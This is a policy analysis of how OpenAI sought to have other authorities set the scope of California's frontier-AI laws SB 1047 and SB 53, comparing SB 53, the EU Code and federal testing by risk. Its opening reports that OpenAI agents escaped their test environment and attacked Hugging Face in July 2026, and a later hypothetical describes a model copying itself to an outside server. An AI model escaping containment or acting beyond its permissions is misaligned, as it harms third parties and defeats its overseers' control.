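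In his announcement, Lutnick also told the centre to use its voluntary testing agreements to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. His examples didn't include manipulation, discrimination, loss of control or nuclear weapons. The argument from classified knowledge is strongest for nuclear weapons, but the centre leads only unclassified evaluations and the Department of Energy has its own nuclear experts. The list isn't exhaustive, so the centre could probably test for loss of control without new instructions. It would be hard to argue that loss of control isn't a demonstrable risk after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

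## Requests that another authority set the scope

A developer can change which harms a law covers, without asking for edits to its definitions, by persuading the drafters to let another authority decide. OpenAI took this approach with both California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. In 2024 it wanted the federal government to handle the whole subject, and in 2025 it wanted California to accept European or federal arrangements in place of its own rules. It is not on record as asking legislators to remove a risk category from either bill.

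Suppose California requires developers to assess loss of control and the federal government doesn't. The federal position could prevail through any of the following:

- Federal displacement, which lawyers call preemption. Congress passes a law that overrides California's, and the duty disappears for everyone.
- Deemed compliance. California keeps the duty, but treats a company that has met another regime's rules as having met it.
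- Deference to future federal guidance. California ties its law to whatever a federal agency later decides, which might drop loss of control or add a harm that nobody in Sacramento had considered.

California's legislature can grant deemed compliance or deference on its own, but only the federal government can displace a state law. A state legislator who thinks Congress should regulate the subject can do little except vote against the bill.

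### OpenAI's letter against SB 1047

In *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)*, a letter dated 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of their importance for national security and American competitiveness. His main example was CBRN weapons. SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General and a new Board of Frontier Models responsibilities in this area, but Kwon thought they belonged to federal bodies such as the National Security Council, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies.

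His best argument was that few people understand both frontier models and weapons, and if states competed with federal agencies to hire them, every agency might end up with too few. This was a reasonable concern about the bill, which would have had California issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks and set standards for auditors. It was a weaker objection to requiring companies to write safety plans, since they would use their own staff.

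Kwon accepted that states had a role too. He suggested they work on bias in hiring, deepfakes, and attracting data centres and power plants. SB 1047 dealt with none of these, so under his division of labour California would not have regulated any of the harms the bill named.

It isn't clear what would have replaced the bill. Kwon pointed to President Biden's executive order, voluntary commitments by AI companies and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, one bill backed the federal AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research computing and the third concerned education. None of these measures would have required a developer to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The executive order required some developers to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it five months later.

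Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024) that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This was nearly right, although Kwon did object to state bodies enforcing rules on CBRN risks. He didn't dispute the definition of critical harm, the harm threshold or any of the bill's exclusions.

Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but doubted that it would. Computerworld's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill as lawmakers prepare to vote* reported his argument that leaving such matters to Congress would also have stopped California from passing its data privacy law, and Californians' data would have had no protection. Fortune (2024) reported that he called OpenAI's warning that companies might leave the state a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company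 offering its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters.

OpenAI's request counts as refused because the legislature passed the bill. Newsom then vetoed it, as the company wanted, but he rejected the company's reasoning. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

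### The request for deemed compliance

In its March 2025 submission on the federal AI Action Plan, OpenAI offered voluntary commitments in exchange for preemption of state law, according to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a newsletter essay by nomadsvagabonds that is critical of the company. Congress would have had to provide the preemption, since the Action Plan couldn't override a state law. The offer would have replaced binding state rules with federal arrangements that a company could decline.

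By August 2025, SB 53 was well advanced, and OpenAI made a more modest request. On 11 August, Lehane (2025) wrote to Governor Newsom on the company's behalf in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Without naming the bill, he asked California to consider frontier developers compliant with the state's requirements if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code or entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency.

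OpenAI had announced the previous week that it would sign the Code. It had also committed to letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, evaluate its models for capabilities relevant to national security. It would therefore have qualified on both grounds almost as soon as California agreed. Meta had refused to sign the Code but could still have qualified by making an agreement with a federal agency.

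Read literally, Lehane's proposal would have had California treat a developer as compliant once it signed the Code, even if it then ignored the safety chapter. Lehane may have meant that developers must also keep their commitments, and a legislative drafter would probably have added that condition. But he didn't propose it or suggest who in California would check.

### What each route would have covered

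The table compares SB 53 with the two substitutes, using the risk lists from earlier sections. A federal agreement could cover whatever the developer and the agency chose, so the last column follows the priorities that the Commerce Department and the Action Plan set out in summer 2025.

| Risk | SB 53 as signed | EU Code | Federal testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help | Yes | Yes |
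| Cyberattack by an unsupervised model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack by a person with a model's help | No, though the July text covered it | Yes | Probably |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Yes | Not a specified risk | Not named |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | Not named |
| Discrimination | No | Must consider it | Not named |

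A developer that chose the Code would have had a longer list of risks to address than under SB 53. It would have had to assess manipulation and consider discrimination. The Code has no separate category for crimes by a model, although it might still have covered some of them as loss of control or as another risk to public safety. It also sets no minimum number of casualties, so it covers much smaller harms.

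A developer that sells in Europe already owes those duties to the EU, so the European route offers California less than it appears to. Deemed compliance wouldn't have required OpenAI to assess any additional risks. It would only have ended California's power to require assessment of the risks in its own law.

The federal route was much narrower. Suppose a developer agreed to let CAISI test its models for biological and cyber risks, then found that one of its models had copied itself to an outside server during internal use, and concluded that a later version might do so with catastrophic results. SB 53 requires a large developer to assess and manage that risk and send summaries of its assessments to the state. If California had deemed the developer compliant, the state couldn't have required any of this, and the testing agreement wouldn't have had to cover the risk.

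Since either route was enough, each company could have chosen the one with fewer requirements for it, and the scope of California's law would have depended on the weaker route. Two developers with equally dangerous models might have had different duties, depending on which document they had signed.

The three lists also serve different purposes. SB 53's list determines what a company must disclose, and the Code's determines what it must assess and keep within acceptable limits. A federal testing agreement lets the government look for a danger, but it doesn't necessarily require the developer to act on the findings.

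### Harmonisation and its critics

OpenAI (2025) described its proposal as harmonisation, and overlapping rules were a real problem. A developer that has assessed how much a model could help someone make bioweapons for the EU's AI Office doesn't make anyone safer by rewriting the assessment for California. If several states had similar laws with slightly different definitions, the developer's safety staff could spend weeks working out whether one test satisfied all of them. OpenAI warned that some 1,000 bills in state legislatures could produce a patchwork of laws, though few of those bills can have concerned catastrophic risk.

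SB 53 creates less duplication than this suggests, because it doesn't prescribe any particular test. A developer may publish the required information in a larger document, such as the system card that companies already release with a new model. Much of what a company writes for Europe could go into the same document.

California accepted the argument against a patchwork of rules as it applied to the state's own cities and counties. SB 53 overrides any rule on developers' management of catastrophic risk that a city or county has adopted since the start of 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this provision among the changes made to address opposition concerns.

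Lehane also argued that national bodies can do safety reviews "that a state simply cannot do", because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. This is true of testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, but SB 53 doesn't require California to test models. It requires companies to publish their plans, report incidents and tell the truth, and a state can enforce those duties without weapons scientists. The argument had been more relevant to SB 1047.

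Secrecy could be a real problem. If a federal tester tells a company that its model correctly answered a classified question, the company can't put that in a public report. But SB 53 already allows redactions for national security, provided that the developer describes what it has left out as far as it safely can. A complete exemption would have gone much further than necessary to protect a few paragraphs.

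Lehane's last argument was that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and benefit if their American rivals had to obey them. But a Chinese company that ignores California's laws is no more likely to sign an agreement with the Commerce Department. The argument therefore depends on SB 53 being burdensome enough to slow American developers down. This seems unlikely, because the law mostly requires disclosures, many of which these companies already made.

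nomadsvagabonds objected that OpenAI wasn't asking for harmonisation at all. Governments harmonise rules when they align their definitions and cut duplicate paperwork, while each keeps the power to enforce its own law. Under OpenAI's proposal, California would have given up that power. The essay made several more specific complaints:

- The Code and the federal agreements are voluntary.
- The Code mostly leaves public disclosure optional.
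- Federal tests have a narrow national security focus, and the government needn't publish the results.
- California can't enforce a federal testing agreement.

The complaint that these arrangements are voluntary is much stronger against the federal agreements. A company that leaves the Code still has to comply with the AI Act or risk a fine, while a developer that withdrew from federal testing would have faced no comparable penalty. But relying on the European rules would still have made California depend on officials in Brussels, who had no duty to protect Californians and might have had other priorities.

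The objection about disclosure applies to both routes and may be the most serious. SB 53 relies on outsiders, such as researchers and journalists, to read what developers publish and notice problems. They can't do that with a confidential federal test or a document written for the AI Office. Employees would also have lost protection if California had treated its whistleblower rules as satisfied, since nothing in the essay's account of the federal agreements suggests that they protect anyone who reports a danger.

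Deemed compliance still works well if the substitute rule is at least as strict and the state can act when a company breaks it.

### What SB 53 accepted

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a clause of roughly that kind. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative way to meet the state's incident reporting rules. The federal document must set reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require reports to California. The table compares this clause with what OpenAI wanted.

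| | OpenAI's request, August 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can replace state rules | Signing a framework like the EU Code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency | A federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state office designates |
| How strict it must be | No condition | Substantially equivalent or stricter |
| Duties it replaces | State requirements in general | Incident reporting |
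| If the developer breaks the substitute rules | Not addressed | The developer violates SB 53 |

The request counts as partly accepted, though only a small part of it was. The clause excludes the Code because the Code isn't federal. A private agreement with CAISI doesn't seem to qualify either, because it isn't a law, a regulation or, in any ordinary sense, a guidance document. A developer would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and send summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state.

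The clause could make a developer's duties stricter. Suppose a federal agency published voluntary guidance asking companies to report every break-in by a model, including those that injured nobody. If the state designated that guidance and a developer chose to follow it instead of California's rules, failing to report a break-in would violate state law. The developer could return to California's narrower definition only by formally revoking its choice. OpenAI had wanted voluntary arrangements to count as compliance with a binding law, but this clause would also make a voluntary standard mandatory for any company that opted in.

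The committee's description of the clause is broader than the text. It wrote that the office could designate federal rules as compliance "with this bill", but the wording in the law is "this section", which is the section on incidents. The committee also suggested that the clause might lay the groundwork for a national standard on incident reporting. This suggestion fits the narrower wording better.

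OpenAI's letter may have helped to produce the clause. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, drafters published no new version of the bill between 17 July and 2 September, so they had about three weeks to consider the letter before the next version. The clause was in the version of 5 September. But the committee didn't include it in its list of concessions to opponents, and the clause rejects both of the arrangements OpenAI had named, so it doesn't look much like a response to the letter. If the clause was already in the July text, the letter can't explain it.

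SB 53 defers to federal authority in a few other places. Like SB 1047, it doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. If a testing agreement counted as a contract and barred a developer from revealing the results, the developer could leave them out of its public report. The law also yields to federal preemption, as it would have to anyway. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of a frontier model or developer, it must follow federal definitions where they suit the law's purposes. This provision defers to future guidance on which companies the law covers, but not on which harms.

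No designation appears to have been published by early October 2026. The office had little to choose from, because Congress had yet to enact a federal framework on AI, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report of 9 September in The Business Times. A federal agency could still issue suitable guidance without Congress, but the office would not have to designate it, because under the clause it only "may" designate a document.

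### Federal attempts to displace state law

Congress came closest to displacing state rules in the summer of 2025, when it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill (Mintz, 2025). The moratorium would have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk along with other state AI laws, and Congress offered no federal law on those risks to replace them. The moratorium did not pass, so California could pass SB 53 that September.

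The administration then tried to discourage state laws in other ways. The Action Plan tied some federal funding to a state's regulatory climate. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation to override them. He told the advisers to exempt laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, but did not mention catastrophic risk. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 stayed in force.

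Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws but, unlike OpenAI, wanted California to act in the meantime. In its 2025 letter supporting SB 53, it wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". When Newsom signed the bill, he also cited the lack of a comprehensive federal framework to justify state action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

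Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, suggested that California's SB 53 could be a blueprint for a coherent national framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law would be too weak. The advocacy group preferred New York's RAISE Act, which, in the version the legislature had passed, would have required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group also wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce standards, because SB 53 is hard to update.

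The objection about updating matters for scope because, if Congress copied SB 53's definitions and displaced state law, only Congress could fix the gaps. At present, another state can cover what SB 53 leaves out, such as assisted cyberattacks, and California can amend its law. A federal law that only set a minimum would avoid this problem, but it would leave developers with the patchwork of state laws they complain about.

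OpenAI changed its position on federal rules in September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December. It wanted common testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity requirements and incident reporting. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the proposal would require models to pass evaluations before release, which SB 53 doesn't.

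AFP called this a reversal in a report carried by NDTV, *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. That is fair, although OpenAI had said in 2024 that it supported federal regulation. It no longer thought voluntary commitments were enough, and it was now willing to support state legislation until Congress acted. A year earlier, it had wanted a voluntary federal agreement to count as compliance with state law.

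OpenAI didn't name a federal bill. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) noted that Congress and regulators would still have to settle the capability thresholds, the powers of independent evaluators and disclosure duties. The company's promise to support state laws "until" Congress acts suggests that it would want a federal law to replace them, but the press accounts don't report that it explicitly asked for this.

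Some of the details OpenAI did specify could widen or narrow the scope. It justified the rules mainly by the danger that AI would speed up its own development. That danger isn't a category in California's SB 53, so a federal law built around it could be broader. But OpenAI said the framework should apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models and shouldn't restrict open models. If that meant exempting any model whose weights the public can download, the law might cover a closed model that could help someone make a bioweapon but not an open model that could give the same help.
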